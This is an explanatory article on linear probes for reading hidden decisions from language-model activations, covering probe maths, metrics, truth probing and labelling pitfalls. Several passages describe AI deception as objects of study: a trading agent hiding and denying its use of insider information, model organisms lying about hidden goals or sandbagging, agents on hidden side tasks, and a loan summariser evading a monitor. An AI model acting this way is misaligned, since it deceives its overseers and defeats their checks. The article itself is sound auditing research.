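# Recovering a language model's hidden decisions with linear probes

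## What a linear probe is and what it reads

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from the numbers a language model computes internally, for example whether a sentence is grammatical or whether the model is about to refuse a request. Its builder trains it on labelled examples without changing the model's weights. Since the model computes these numbers before it writes its next word, a probe can sometimes recover a hidden decision, meaning one that the output has not yet stated, leaves out or contradicts. Auditors would like to find such decisions.

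Instead of using a probe, an auditor can read the reasoning that many models write before they answer, but that reasoning may omit what determined the answer. *Truth is Universal* (2024) recounts an experiment in which a model playing a stock trader acted on insider information and noted in its scratchpad that it was "best to maintain that the decision was based on market analysis". In that case, the scratchpad revealed the concealment. In *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?*, Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found that hidden computation can settle a loan decision while the written rationale justifies the decision only by the applicant's finances. Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025), whom they cite, had already found written reasoning that omitted the cue behind an answer.

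### From tokens to the next word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation in full, but an outline is enough to understand what a probe does.

The model first looks up a vector, the embedding, for each token in the text. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. Both compute something from the vector and add the result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it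 is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far, and what one layer adds stays unless a later layer removes it.

An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. Most probes read it from the residual stream. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, which are ordinary sizes for a small model. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore produces 3,200 activations, or about 13 million numbers. A typical probe reads one of those activations.

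After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix, which holds one set of weights for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, or logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The model picks a token using only the vector at the last position, appends the token to the text and repeats the process. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last one has access to the entire input. This makes it a natural place to look for a decision that depends on the whole input.

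### The probe and its simplest rival

Write h for an activation. A linear probe has one weight for each number in h, collected in a vector w, and one further number b. It computes

score = w·h + b,

where w·h means: multiply each number in h by its weight and add up the products. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), then turns the score into a value between 0 and 1, which one can read as the probability that the property is present. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, the usual threshold. For a residual stream of 4,096 numbers the probe has 4,097 numbers of its own.

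The most common way to find w and b is logistic regression, which chooses the values that make the known labels as probable as possible. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trained such a probe to tell grammatical sentences from scrambled ones, with the usual penalty on large weights (regularisation). Without some constraint, a probe with thousands of weights and few training examples can fit patterns that occur in those examples only by chance.

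The simplest alternative to logistic regression sets w to the mean activation of the positive class minus the mean activation of the negative class, which requires no optimization. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) studies this difference of class means closely, and a toy case shows how its direction can differ from the one logistic regression finds.

Suppose that each activation has only two numbers, and that an auditor recorded one activation for each of four loan applications as a model read them. The activations were (2, 0) and (4, 2) for the two applications the model later declined, and (0, 0) and (2, 2) for the two it approved. The declined pair averages (3, 1) and the approved pair (1, 1), so the difference of means is w = (2, 0). The auditor sets b = −4 to put the threshold halfway between the two averages. The declined applications then score 0 and 4, and the approved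 ones score −4 and 0. The probe cannot distinguish the declined application from the approved one that also scores 0, because both are exactly on the threshold.

With w = (1, −1) and b = −1, both declined applications score 1 and both approved ones score −1, so the classes are perfectly separated. The logistic function turns these scores into 0.73 and 0.27. Trained on these four points without a penalty on its weights, logistic regression moves towards this direction. The second number averages 1 in both classes, but giving it a negative weight helps because the two numbers rise together within each class, and subtracting one from the other cancels that shared movement.

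Neither method is better for every purpose. In the toy case, declining an application adds (2, 0) to the activation, and an unrelated feature adds (2, 2) to some applications of both kinds. The difference of means recovers (2, 0) exactly, while logistic regression tilts away from it to sort the applications better. Marks and Tegmark describe this situation. In their experiments on LLaMA-2 models, the two methods separated true from false statements about equally well, but intervening on the activations along the difference-of-means directions had more influence on the models' answers. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared four kinds of probe on true and false statements. Logistic regression and the support vector machine, another linear classifier, were the most accurate. The difference of means did reasonably well, and a small neural network did worse than the linear methods.

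It is somewhat surprising that such a simple formula works at all on a deep, nonlinear network. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) offer an explanation based on the architecture. The unembedding matrix and part of the attention block are linear, so any feature the model passes through them must lie along directions that stay the same across contexts. The argument covers only such features. When they trained a tiny model with a nonlinear output stage on modular division, the model reached about 95% accuracy, but in some runs a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. A linear probe that finds nothing may therefore have missed information present in another form.

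### Counting hits and errors

A probe's accuracy on the examples it was fitted to is poor evidence of how well it works on new examples, because it may have learned peculiarities of the original ones. Researchers therefore fit the probe on training data and measure its accuracy on held-out data, often with an 80/20 split. Examples that are too similar should go in the same set. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) takes many activations from each written chain of reasoning and keeps all the activations from one question in the same set, so that no probe is tested on a chain it was trained on.

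In a hypothetical set of 100 held-out loan applications, the model declined 10, and the probe flags 8 of those 10 and 9 of the 90 approved. Its true positive rate is 8 out of 10, or 0.8, and the other two are missed decisions. Its false positive rate is 9 out of 90, or 0.1, and those nine are false alarms. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 8 out of 17, or about 0.47. It depends heavily on how rare the positive cases are. If the 10 declined applications were among 1,000 instead of 100, the same two rates would produce 99 false alarms, and precision would drop to about 0.07.

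All of these counts require an independent standard for what the model actually decided. An auditor who takes the labels from the model's own account, and then checks the probe against that same account, can get excellent figures that leave out false alarms and missed decisions.

The two error rates also depend on the threshold, since a lower one catches more decisions but raises more false alarms. Researchers can compare probes without choosing a threshold by using the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. Wang and colleagues interpret it more usefully as the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. The toy case has four pairs of one declined and one approved application. The difference of means puts three pairs in the right order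 and ties on one, for an AUROC of 3.5 / 4, or 0.875. The second probe gets all four right and scores 1.

AUROC is often used when positives are scarce. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, only 17% of cases were positive for one model and 28% for another, so a classifier that always answered "no" would have been right 83% and 72% of the time, but its AUROC would have been 0.5. But an auditor cannot tell from a high AUROC how many false alarms to expect at the threshold the audit will use.

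The model's output also contains a score of this kind, called the logit margin. When a model must answer YES or NO, the margin is the logit for YES minus the logit for NO. With logits of 5 and 3, the margin is 2, and the probability of YES is 0.88 if these are the only two options. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, write the margin as the final activation multiplied by the difference between the two tokens' unembedding weights. The margin is therefore a linear probe whose weights are already part of the model. In their logic tests, much of the knowledge that seemed hidden was already visible in the margin.

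### How probing developed

The name comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image classifiers. At each layer, Alain and Bengio fitted softmax(Wh + b), the multi-class version of the logistic probe, to predict what the picture showed, without altering the model. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. In ResNet-50, a widely used image model, the probe's error fell almost steadily from 0.99 on the raw pixels to 0.31 at the deepest point they measured. No layer can add information about the picture that the pixels lacked, so Alain and Bengio explain that the layers rearrange the information into a form that a linear classifier can use. Probe accuracy measures how well a linear classifier can use the information at a given layer. For example, a linear probe is unlikely to identify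 a lion from the raw pixels, even though they contain all the information about the lion that the last layer does.

A few years later, researchers began looking for truth in language models. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find it without labels. They wrote out each yes-no question twice, once with each answer, and searched for a direction that gave the two versions probabilities adding up to 1, with neither close to 0.5. Classifying answers with this direction was correct on 71.2% of questions on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. When they filled one model's prompt with wrong answers, the model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's stayed about the same. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State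 of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used labels. They collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, trained a classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the model. Their classifier had three hidden layers, so it was not linear, but it also predicted truth from activations.

Their method remains in use. *LUMOS (2026)* applies it to multiple-choice questions and picks the layer by AUROC on held-out data, and *OpenHalDet (2026)* includes a version of it in a benchmark for detecting fabricated answers. More elaborate tools have not replaced linear probes. Saurez and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation in which sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into many rarely active features, did not consistently beat simple linear baselines.

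Much of the other work since then has asked what these classifiers had found. Levinstein and Herrmann showed in 2023 that Azaria and Mitchell's classifier failed on statements containing the word "not". Marks and Tegmark suggested a possible explanation. In a sentence such as "The city of Paris is in France", truth correlates with a close association between the two names, and inserting "not" reverses the truth but leaves the association. The directions related to truth also change in relative strength with depth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs (2026)* found that at layer 7 of the model it studied, a direction that flips when a sentence is negated accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and a direction that holds for both kinds of sentence accounted for about 10%. By the middle layers, the second direction accounted for more than the first.

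Searching without labels has a related problem. Burns and colleagues' criterion picks out a prominent feature that behaves consistently under negation, but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge (2024)* points out that this feature need not be the model's knowledge. *Truth-value judgment in language models (2024)* relays the objection that such a probe may find what is true from a perspective other than the model's. More recently, *LLM Knowledge is Brittle (2025)* argues that representations of truthfulness rest on superficial resemblance.

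*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models (2024)* notes that probing is correlational. A successful probe therefore shows that an activation carries information about a decision, but not whether the model uses that information. The label may also be ambiguous, because a judgement that a request is harmful, a plan to refuse it and the settled decision to refuse usually occur together, so a probe trained to detect one may detect another instead.

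## Naming the decision the probe is to recover

The difference between a judgement, a plan and a decision is clearest when a model answers a request that it assesses as harmful. Suppose a user asks a chat model for an email that tricks people into revealing their bank passwords, and adds that the email is for a novel. The model's activations clearly indicate a harmful request, but the model writes the email. A probe that flags this request is correct if it is meant to detect harm, but gives a false positive if it is meant to detect refusal. An auditor therefore has to name the probe's target before collecting any labels.

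### Four signals at one token

Chat models place each request in a template, whose last few tokens follow the user's text and open the model's turn. At the last template token, just before the reply, a probe may pick up at least four things. One is the model's judgement of the input, in this case that the email would help commit fraud. Another is its plan, meaning how strongly it is disposed to refuse or comply. There may also be a settled decision that determines what the reply will do. The activation must also carry whatever the model needs to produce the next word, such as "Sure" or "Sorry".

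Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, write the score of a harm monitor as a mixture of judgement and plan:

score = a · judgement + b · plan + noise.

The judgement term summarizes features of the request, such as its topic and the act it asks for. The plan term rises with the probability that the model will refuse. Nobody can work out a and b from the score alone, because the model forms its plan from many of the same features. Their sizes still matter, because the story about a novel makes refusal less likely. If b is large, the story also lowers the score, and the monitor misses the same request that the model failed to refuse. If a dominates, the score can stay high even when the model complies.

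Some evidence suggests that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared a model's activations at two positions. At the last token of the user's text, harmful requests that the model accepted resembled harmful requests that it refused. At the last template token, they resembled harmless requests that it accepted. The request for the email would then look harmful at the first position and acceptable a few tokens later. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) also found a raised harm reading on requests that the model answered. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that the directions for harm and refusal were nearly at right angles in one reasoning model.

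A plan can be more or less definite, and it can exist well before a decision does. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) note in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that a chat model that writes no reasoning has to decide whether to refuse before its first reply token. This is slightly simplified, since a reply that opens with "I" can still become a refusal or an answer. Reasoning models write at length before they answer, and when Yamaguchi and colleagues fixed the reasoning text in advance, the outcome varied much less. In models trained to imitate another model's reasoning, small differences in the opening sentence could fully determine whether the model refused. At the end of the prompt, a probe on such a model might find a judgement and a loose plan but no decision, because the model would not decide until it had written that sentence.

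A plan is easiest to distinguish from the next word when it concerns something further ahead in the text. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained linear probes at a line break in rhyming verse to predict the word that would later complete the rhyme. The model has other words to write first, so a probe that succeeds there is detecting more than the next word. The paper calls what such probes find "planning-compatible", which leaves open whether the model has settled on the rhyme.

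### Not yet written, omitted or denied

If the model in the example has decided to comply but has not yet written its decision, the reply will soon show it, and an auditor can check the probe against the reply. In that case, the probe's only benefit is an earlier warning.

Suppose instead that the model writes the email but deliberately makes it too clumsy to fool anyone, without saying so. Its reply then omits the decision, and a reader could easily mistake the result for poor writing. The model may never correct that impression. If the user asks whether this was the model's best attempt and it answers "yes", it denies the decision. The agent in the previous section's stock-trading simulation can do both. It leaves the insider tip out of its report, and may deny having known of the merger when its manager asks.

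Denials are hard to check from the text. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compares two model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known trait. Both deny having the same hidden goal in transcripts with the same structure, but only one is lying. The reference for whether a denial is a lie therefore has to come from the record of how each model was trained.

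Hollinsworth and colleagues target statements that the model believes to be false. They exclude statements that mislead while being true, so a report that leaves out the insider tip but contains only true sentences falls outside their definition. To detect such omissions when monitoring agents, they insert a question after each action, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and compare the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". If the agent has been pursuing a hidden task, "No" is false, which gives the probe a false denial to score instead of an omission. The auditor supplies both answers, though, so a high score is evidence that "No" conflicts with what the model has done but doesn't show when the model decided to do it.

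### Whether there is a decision to find

An auditor can look for a decision that the model never made. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a guessing game where the model secretly picks one of ten numbers and answers yes-or-no questions about it. After every turn, the researchers asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, which number it had picked. GPT-4o changed its answer on 43% of turns, and Seed-1.6, the steadiest model in this game, changed its answer on 17%. Luo and colleagues treated these answers as readings of an internal belief and concluded that the models' hidden goals drift unless the prompt states the target.

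The answers would also vary if the model had never made a secret choice. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested this on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The prompt listed ten numbered options and continued: "Secretly choose one of them. Do not reveal it. Respond only with DONE." A script wrote the reply "DONE", then five questions and their answers. At six points in the game, Shkolnikov asked the model which option it had chosen and measured the probability it gave to each of the ten numbers.

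With no choice in the context, the models' answers spread over the ten options and drifted from one point to the next. The models could keep a choice once the context contained one. When the system prompt added: "Your secret choice for this game is index 8.", option 8 received about 99.9% of the answer probability, and the drift fell to essentially zero. Asked for the number listed under the chosen option, both models gave the right one in all 160 cases. Shkolnikov also let the model pick an option at random and put that pick into the conversation. Later answers followed it in about 99% of branches.

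With fixed weights, a model's activations depend only on the tokens so far. Chance enters when the model picks the next token, and in this game the script had already fixed every token. Each run therefore reaches the end of "DONE" with the same activations at every layer and position, and any probe would return the same score in every run. This rules out a choice that differs between runs, such as option 3 in one and option 7 in another, because the activations would have to differ too. A model could still have a favourite that it names in every run, but the spread of the answers counts against a strong favourite here.

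Even a correct answer late in the game would be weak evidence that the model had made a choice, because a model that never chose anything can arrive at option 8 by elimination. Two of the scripted answers narrow the options, and by the last reading only option 8 is left.

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) turns a similar argument into a proof. Suppose the host of a game of Hangman has shown the pattern _ A _ E, and both CAKE and GAME fit the conversation. The player guesses K. If the secret is CAKE, the host must fill in the letter, and if it is GAME, the host must say no. A host that sees only the public conversation has the same information in both cases, so it gives the same reply or draws its reply from the same probabilities. It therefore cannot guarantee both that the conversation leaves the secret undetermined and that its replies fit one fixed word.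 Private memory solves this, as does private reasoning if the system keeps it, but ordinary chat interfaces discard the reasoning between turns. An audit transcript must therefore include any private text the model could still read when it computed the activation.

Refusal differs from the guessing game because the request gives the model grounds for choosing, so a decision may well exist before the reply. But suppose the model refuses the request for the email in six out of ten sampled replies. All ten start from the same activation, so a probe on the last template token must flag all of them or none. Flagging all ten raises four false alarms, and flagging none misses six refusals. A better probe would not help, because the runs differ only once the model starts picking words. The auditor can instead have the probe predict the probability of refusal, which is the same for all ten runs.

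### The final answer or the next word

Even when a decision exists, a probe trained to predict it may detect the next word instead. A model that reasons in writing often mentions several candidate answers before settling on one. If the candidate it is about to write is also its final answer, a successful probe could be detecting either. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) separates the two with a method called emission-controlled dual-target probing, which probes positions where the next candidate and the final answer differ.

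Han and colleagues' main test, DecisionDepth, consists of synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers. Each candidate appears once in the puzzle and in the same role, so surface features don't reveal the answer. The model writes out its reasoning and finishes with an answer line. Han and colleagues kept the cases where the final answer was correct and looked for the first wrong candidate the model named before naming the right one. They took the activation at the token just before that name and fitted two probes of the same design to it, one to predict the next candidate mentioned, M, and one to predict the final answer, F.

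Each probe gives candidate k the score (Ux)·(Va_k), where x is the normalised activation, a_k is the model's own vector for the candidate, and U and V are learned matrices that reduce x and a_k to four numbers each. For any one candidate, the score is still a weighted sum of the numbers in x. The probe predicts the candidate with the highest score.

The two targets are not equally easy to guess. With K candidates, a random guess at the final answer is right 1/K of the time. The next mention is always a wrong candidate at these positions, so a probe that had learned only to avoid the right answer would find it 1/(K − 1) of the time. With five candidates, these baselines, or nulls, are 0.20 and 0.25. The emission gap compares how far each probe gets above its own null:

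gap = [accuracy(M) − mean of 1/(K − 1)] − [accuracy(F) − mean of 1/K].

On 353 puzzles, the probe for the next mention in Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, reached an accuracy of .966 against a null of .234. The probe for the final answer, fitted to the same activations, reached .221 against .186. The first probe therefore beat its null by .732 and the second by .035, a difference of about .70. Han and colleagues had decided beforehand to call a target readable only if its accuracy was at least three standard errors above its null, and the final answer was only 1.7 above. An auditor who fitted only the answer probe would have seen that it did poorly, but would not have learned that the next mention could be decoded almost perfectly from the same activations.

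| Model and task | Next mention (null) | Final answer (null) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | .966 (.234) | .221 (.186) | .696 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | .867 (.244) | .240 (.192) | .575 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Logical Deduction | .705 (.211) | .166 (.173) | .511 |

The figures are medians over three fits, so the gaps do not always exactly match the differences between the accuracies. The third row, from a public set of ordering puzzles, is weaker evidence because some of its positions come after the model has already named the right answer. As expected, accuracy on the next mention fell to roughly the level of guessing in two controls, one in which Han and colleagues shuffled its labels and one in which they read a random position in the same text. The result also held in earlier layers, although one would most expect to find the next word in the last. In Qwen3.5-4B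 the next mention was readable from layer 20 of 32 onwards, at .906 or better, while the final answer was not readable at any layer they tried.

A low score for the final answer could mean only that the probe is insensitive. To check, Han and colleagues planted a signal by adding the vector for the right answer to each activation, then refitted the probe. In Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy was .221 with nothing added, .249 with the signal at about a thirtieth of full strength, .317 at a tenth and .975 at full strength. The probe can therefore detect a fairly faint signal of this form, but the test does not cover other directions along which the model may store its answer. On the ordering puzzles, the probe missed the signal at a tenth of full strength, so its failure to find the final answer there is weaker evidence that the answer is absent.

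DecisionDepth itself also contains hints of a weak answer signal. When Han and colleagues included positions after the model had named the right answer, they had 883 cases, and the final answer became readable at .232, against .187 for guessing. That margin of .045 is barely larger than the .035 in the main test, so the main test may have missed the threshold only because it had fewer cases.

The order reversed when Qwen3-8B reasoned at length before answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Probes predicted its final answer much better than the next option it would mention. At layer 22, the probe for the final answer beat a fixed guess at the most common letter by .628, and the probe for the next mention beat it by .230. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the answer probe gave the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%,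 so it followed the model's choice rather than the correct answer. It also worked at positions before the model had mentioned any option. The next mention is harder to predict because it keeps changing during a response while the final answer stays the same, so the size of the difference should be interpreted with caution.

The cause of the reversal is unclear. The model, task, positions and probe all changed, and the new probe used attention to combine activations from all the text so far. Han and colleagues tried to separate these factors by testing two models on both tasks with the new probe. In an exploratory run on MMLU, Qwen3.5-4B also gave a stronger reading for the final answer than for the next mention. If that result holds, the choice of model cannot fully explain the reversal, because the same model had given the stronger reading for the next mention on DecisionDepth.

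The DecisionDepth half of the comparison produced no usable figures because the probes for the next mention did not train properly. For Qwen3.5-4B, only 2 of 12 probes lowered their loss, or measured error, on the training data. A probe that has not learned its training examples gives no evidence about whether the activations contain the next mention. The simpler probe had found it at .966 in the same model on the same puzzles, although with the long reasoning mode switched off. Before reporting that a model shows no sign of a decision, an auditor should check that the training loss fell and that the probe can recover a planted signal.

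The request for the fraudulent email poses the same problem at the last template token. If every reply that begins with "Sure" goes on to comply, a probe for compliance and a probe for "Sure" will flag the same cases. To tell the two apart, the auditor needs replies with misleading openings, such as ones that begin with "Sure" and then give only advice on avoiding fraud. Mishra and colleagues found that a search for stock refusal phrases had miscounted many hedges and unusually worded refusals as answers. Such replies are useful here if someone reads and labels them correctly.

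### Wording the claim

An auditor can test a draft claim such as "the probe shows that the model had decided to write the fraudulent email" by replacing the decision with something else the probe might have detected. For example, the model might have judged the email harmful, been inclined to write it, or been about to write the word "Sure". If all the evidence fits one of these alternatives as well as it fits the original claim, the auditor has not shown a decision.

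Different test cases rule out different things a probe might recover instead of the intended decision. Harmful requests that the model answers, and harmless ones that it refuses, distinguish whether the model judges a request harmful from whether it refuses. Repeated sampling from one prompt shows whether the model had settled on an action or only leaned towards it. Replies with misleading openings distinguish the action from the next word.

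The verb used to report a probe's result needs the same care. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as an example. If a layer's activations predict refusal, that supports saying that refusal is decodable from the layer, but not that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it. Saying that changing the activations changes refusal requires an experiment that changes them, and the result covers only the conditions tested. An auditor who has only a successful probe, with labels that record what the model went on to do, could defend this claim: "On held-out requests of this kind, a linear probe at the last template token predicted whether the model would comply."

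## Choosing the labels

A probe learns whatever best separates its positive examples from its negative ones, so the labels determine what it detects, regardless of what the auditor names it. For example, the model accepted the request for the fraudulent email. That request is a positive example if the labels come from a list of harmful requests, but a negative one if they record refusals.

Some labels come from outside the audited model, such as from an answer key, a log of events, another model's verdict or the audited model's training records. Others are model-supplied, which means they come from the audited model's own answers and behaviour. Model-supplied labels are easy to get for almost any input, but they bring the model's mistakes about itself into the probe's training data.

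### Labels from outside the model

An answer key records only which answers are correct, so it can't show whether a model that got a maths question wrong failed on purpose or didn't know how to solve it. Even a probe meant only to detect correct answers may instead learn which answers the model endorses, because models usually endorse their right answers and reject their wrong ones.

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, looked at cases where an answer's correctness differs from the model's own judgement of it. Four models answered each maths problem and each question about film actors eight times. For every question with both right and wrong answers, Lu took one of each and asked the model in a separate turn, "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" Lu kept only confident replies, with a probability of "Yes" of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3. Lu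 then fitted a difference of class means to activations from the end of the answer, before the model read the follow-up question, using labels from the answer key alone.

A probe for correctness should rank right answers that the model rejected above wrong answers that it endorsed. When trained on one subject and tested on the other, the probe tended to rank the wrong answers higher for all four models, whichever subject it was trained on. The AUROC for this reversed ranking was between 0.567 and 0.874. Lu selected these conflicting cases, so the result does not show how often they occur in ordinary use.

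A short calculation shows how this can happen. Let o be +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and let s be +1 if the model endorses the answer and −1 if it rejects it. In a simplified version of Lu's model, the activation is

h = o·u + s·v + noise,

where u is the direction for correctness and v the direction for self-judgement. Suppose the training data contain only right answers that the model endorses and wrong ones that it rejects. The difference of means is then w = 2u + 2v. Between a wrong answer that the model endorses and a right one that it rejects, the activation differs on average by 2v − 2u, so their scores differ by

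w·(2v − 2u) = 4|v|² − 4|u|².

If self-judgement moves the activation further than correctness does, the wrong answer gets the higher score.

An environment log is usually a better record of what an agent did than the agent's own account. It lists the files the agent opened, the commands it ran and the messages it sent, but not its reasons. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a model that Farquhar and colleagues (2025) trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model came to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically.

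A log would contain every slanted summary, but an auditor could not tell from it whether the model was deliberately hiding its reason or had only acquired a habit of criticising certain applicants. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely in such a narrow task. If the auditor labels each slanted summary as a hidden decision to discriminate, the probe may learn to recognise nationalities instead of hidden decisions.

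Another model can supply some of the interpretation missing from a log. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave agents a hidden side task alongside their main one and had Claude Haiku 5.5 judge which task each step served. They labelled steps from the first side-task action onwards as positive and earlier steps as negative. But the agents' instructions included the side task from the start. If an agent already has a plan in those earlier steps, a probe that correctly detects it will appear to raise false alarms.

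A judge can also share the audited model's blind spots. Hollinsworth and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to label the answers that models developed in China gave to 90 politically sensitive questions, because it does not share their censorship. A judge with the same censorship would probably have accepted the same falsehoods. Even a well-informed judge checks answers against the facts, but a model that has absorbed the official account might state a falsehood sincerely. Hollinsworth and colleagues also discarded every answer on which the judge was less than 90% confident either way, so their figures leave out the ambiguous cases. They estimate that 0.74% of their training labels are wrong, but they measured this against Claude Fable 5's labels, so the estimate misses any mistake that Fable 5 would also make. Even a low error rate can matter when hidden decisions are rare.

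The auditor of a model organism knows which trait the training was meant to produce, but it is less certain that the model has that trait in the relevant sense. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of open-weight organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. One family was trained to underperform on tests, and its makers wrote that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". Another organism, trained to treat its user as a woman, still assumed that the user was a man 23% of the time in new situations. When a probe fails to flag such a model's denial as a lie, either the probe or the label may be wrong.

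Cooney and colleagues tried to make the labels more reliable by training 13 organisms that reason in writing and keeping only responses whose reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. When asked to translate a sentence into French, one organism reasoned that its user was female and chose the feminine forms, but it denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. In new situations, organisms of this kind acted on the planted gender in 60% of cases when built on Qwen 3.5 27B and 78% when built on Qwen 3.6 27B.

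This filter creates a circularity that Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so the test set contains only lies that some method can detect, in this case reading the model's reasoning. A judge model that also read the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers), and Cooney and colleagues attribute part of that success to the filter. Such labels provide no evidence about lies that a model never spells out in its reasoning.

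### Labels from the model itself

The most direct way to get a label from a model is to ask it. Lu's endorsed wrong answers show that the model's reply can't replace an answer key, and the reply can also misdescribe what the model has just done. To train a probe for lying, Cooney and colleagues asked models which country a city was in, with instructions to answer honestly, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. After each answer, they asked whether the model had lied, and they discarded cases in which an honest model falsely confessed. They could identify these cases because they knew the instruction and knew that the model could answer correctly under a neutral prompt. An auditor who had only the confession would label the honest answer as a lie, and might train a probe that makes the same mistake.

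The same action can have different causes, so labels based on what the model goes on to do may be less objective than they seem. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained models on a game in which they should tell an ally the value of a secret bit, 0 or 1, and tell a rival the opposite. Two of the models gave every rival the same value, whatever the bit was. Their answers to rivals were false in 46.5% and 53.5% of cases, because a fixed answer is wrong about half the time. If the auditor labels each false answer as a decision to lie, about half the trials with rivals become positive examples, although the model treated all of them alike. The auditor can detect this problem by comparing the rate of false answers when the bit is 0 with the rate when it is 1.

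Auditors often use refusal, a special case of later action, to label requests as harmful. Smith and colleagues point out that models vary widely in whether they refuse after careful reasoning or in response to a surface cue. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer process because of the word "kill". The harmless request would then be labeled harmful, and a probe trained on many such labels could learn to detect alarming words.

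A self-report is a model's answer to a question about its own computation, but models often fail to report information that a probe can read. To test for this failure, researchers need to know what happened inside the model. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the residual stream at layer 16 while a model processed an ordinary benchmark question, then asked the model whether its computation had changed. Ferrara also included matched sham runs with no alteration, so a model that always or never reports a change scores at chance.

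None of the eight models in the main comparison reported the alterations reliably. For two of them, Ferrara also trained linear probes to distinguish altered from sham runs. Ferrara ran each of 96 questions with and without the alteration and averaged the activations over the prompt, which gave two vectors per question. The probe was trained on 144 of these vectors and tested on the other 48. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it classified 46 correctly, an accuracy of 0.958 against a chance level of 0.5. When Ferrara shuffled the labels and refitted the probe 200 times, no refit did as well. At layers 20 and 24, closer to the output, new probes made no errors on the test vectors.

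In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) set a harder task. OLMo 3 32B read nine numbered sentences while the researchers added a vector, four times as long as a typical activation, to every token of one sentence. The model then had to name the altered sentence. A linear probe also had to identify it, using the activation at the position where the model would answer. Because OLMo's developers publish intermediate versions of the model, the researchers could compare the probe's answers with the model's at different stages of training.

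| Model and question | Probe accuracy | Model's own report | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B: was anything altered? | 0.958 | 0.5005 (AUROC) | 0.5 |
| Mistral-7B: was anything altered? | 0.750 | 0.5011 (AUROC) | 0.5 |
| OLMo 3 32B, early in training: which sentence? | 0.983 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| OLMo 3 32B, released base model: which sentence? | 0.991 | 0.896 | 0.111 |

Qwen2.5-7B almost always reported no change, so an auditor who used its reports as labels would have had hardly any positive examples to train on. Its stated confidence was more informative, separating altered from sham runs with an AUROC of 0.647. After Ferrara fine-tuned the same model to report such alterations, it correctly classified all 100 altered and 100 sham runs, using directions that were not in its training data. The original model's failure to report the change is therefore weak evidence that its activations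 lacked the information.

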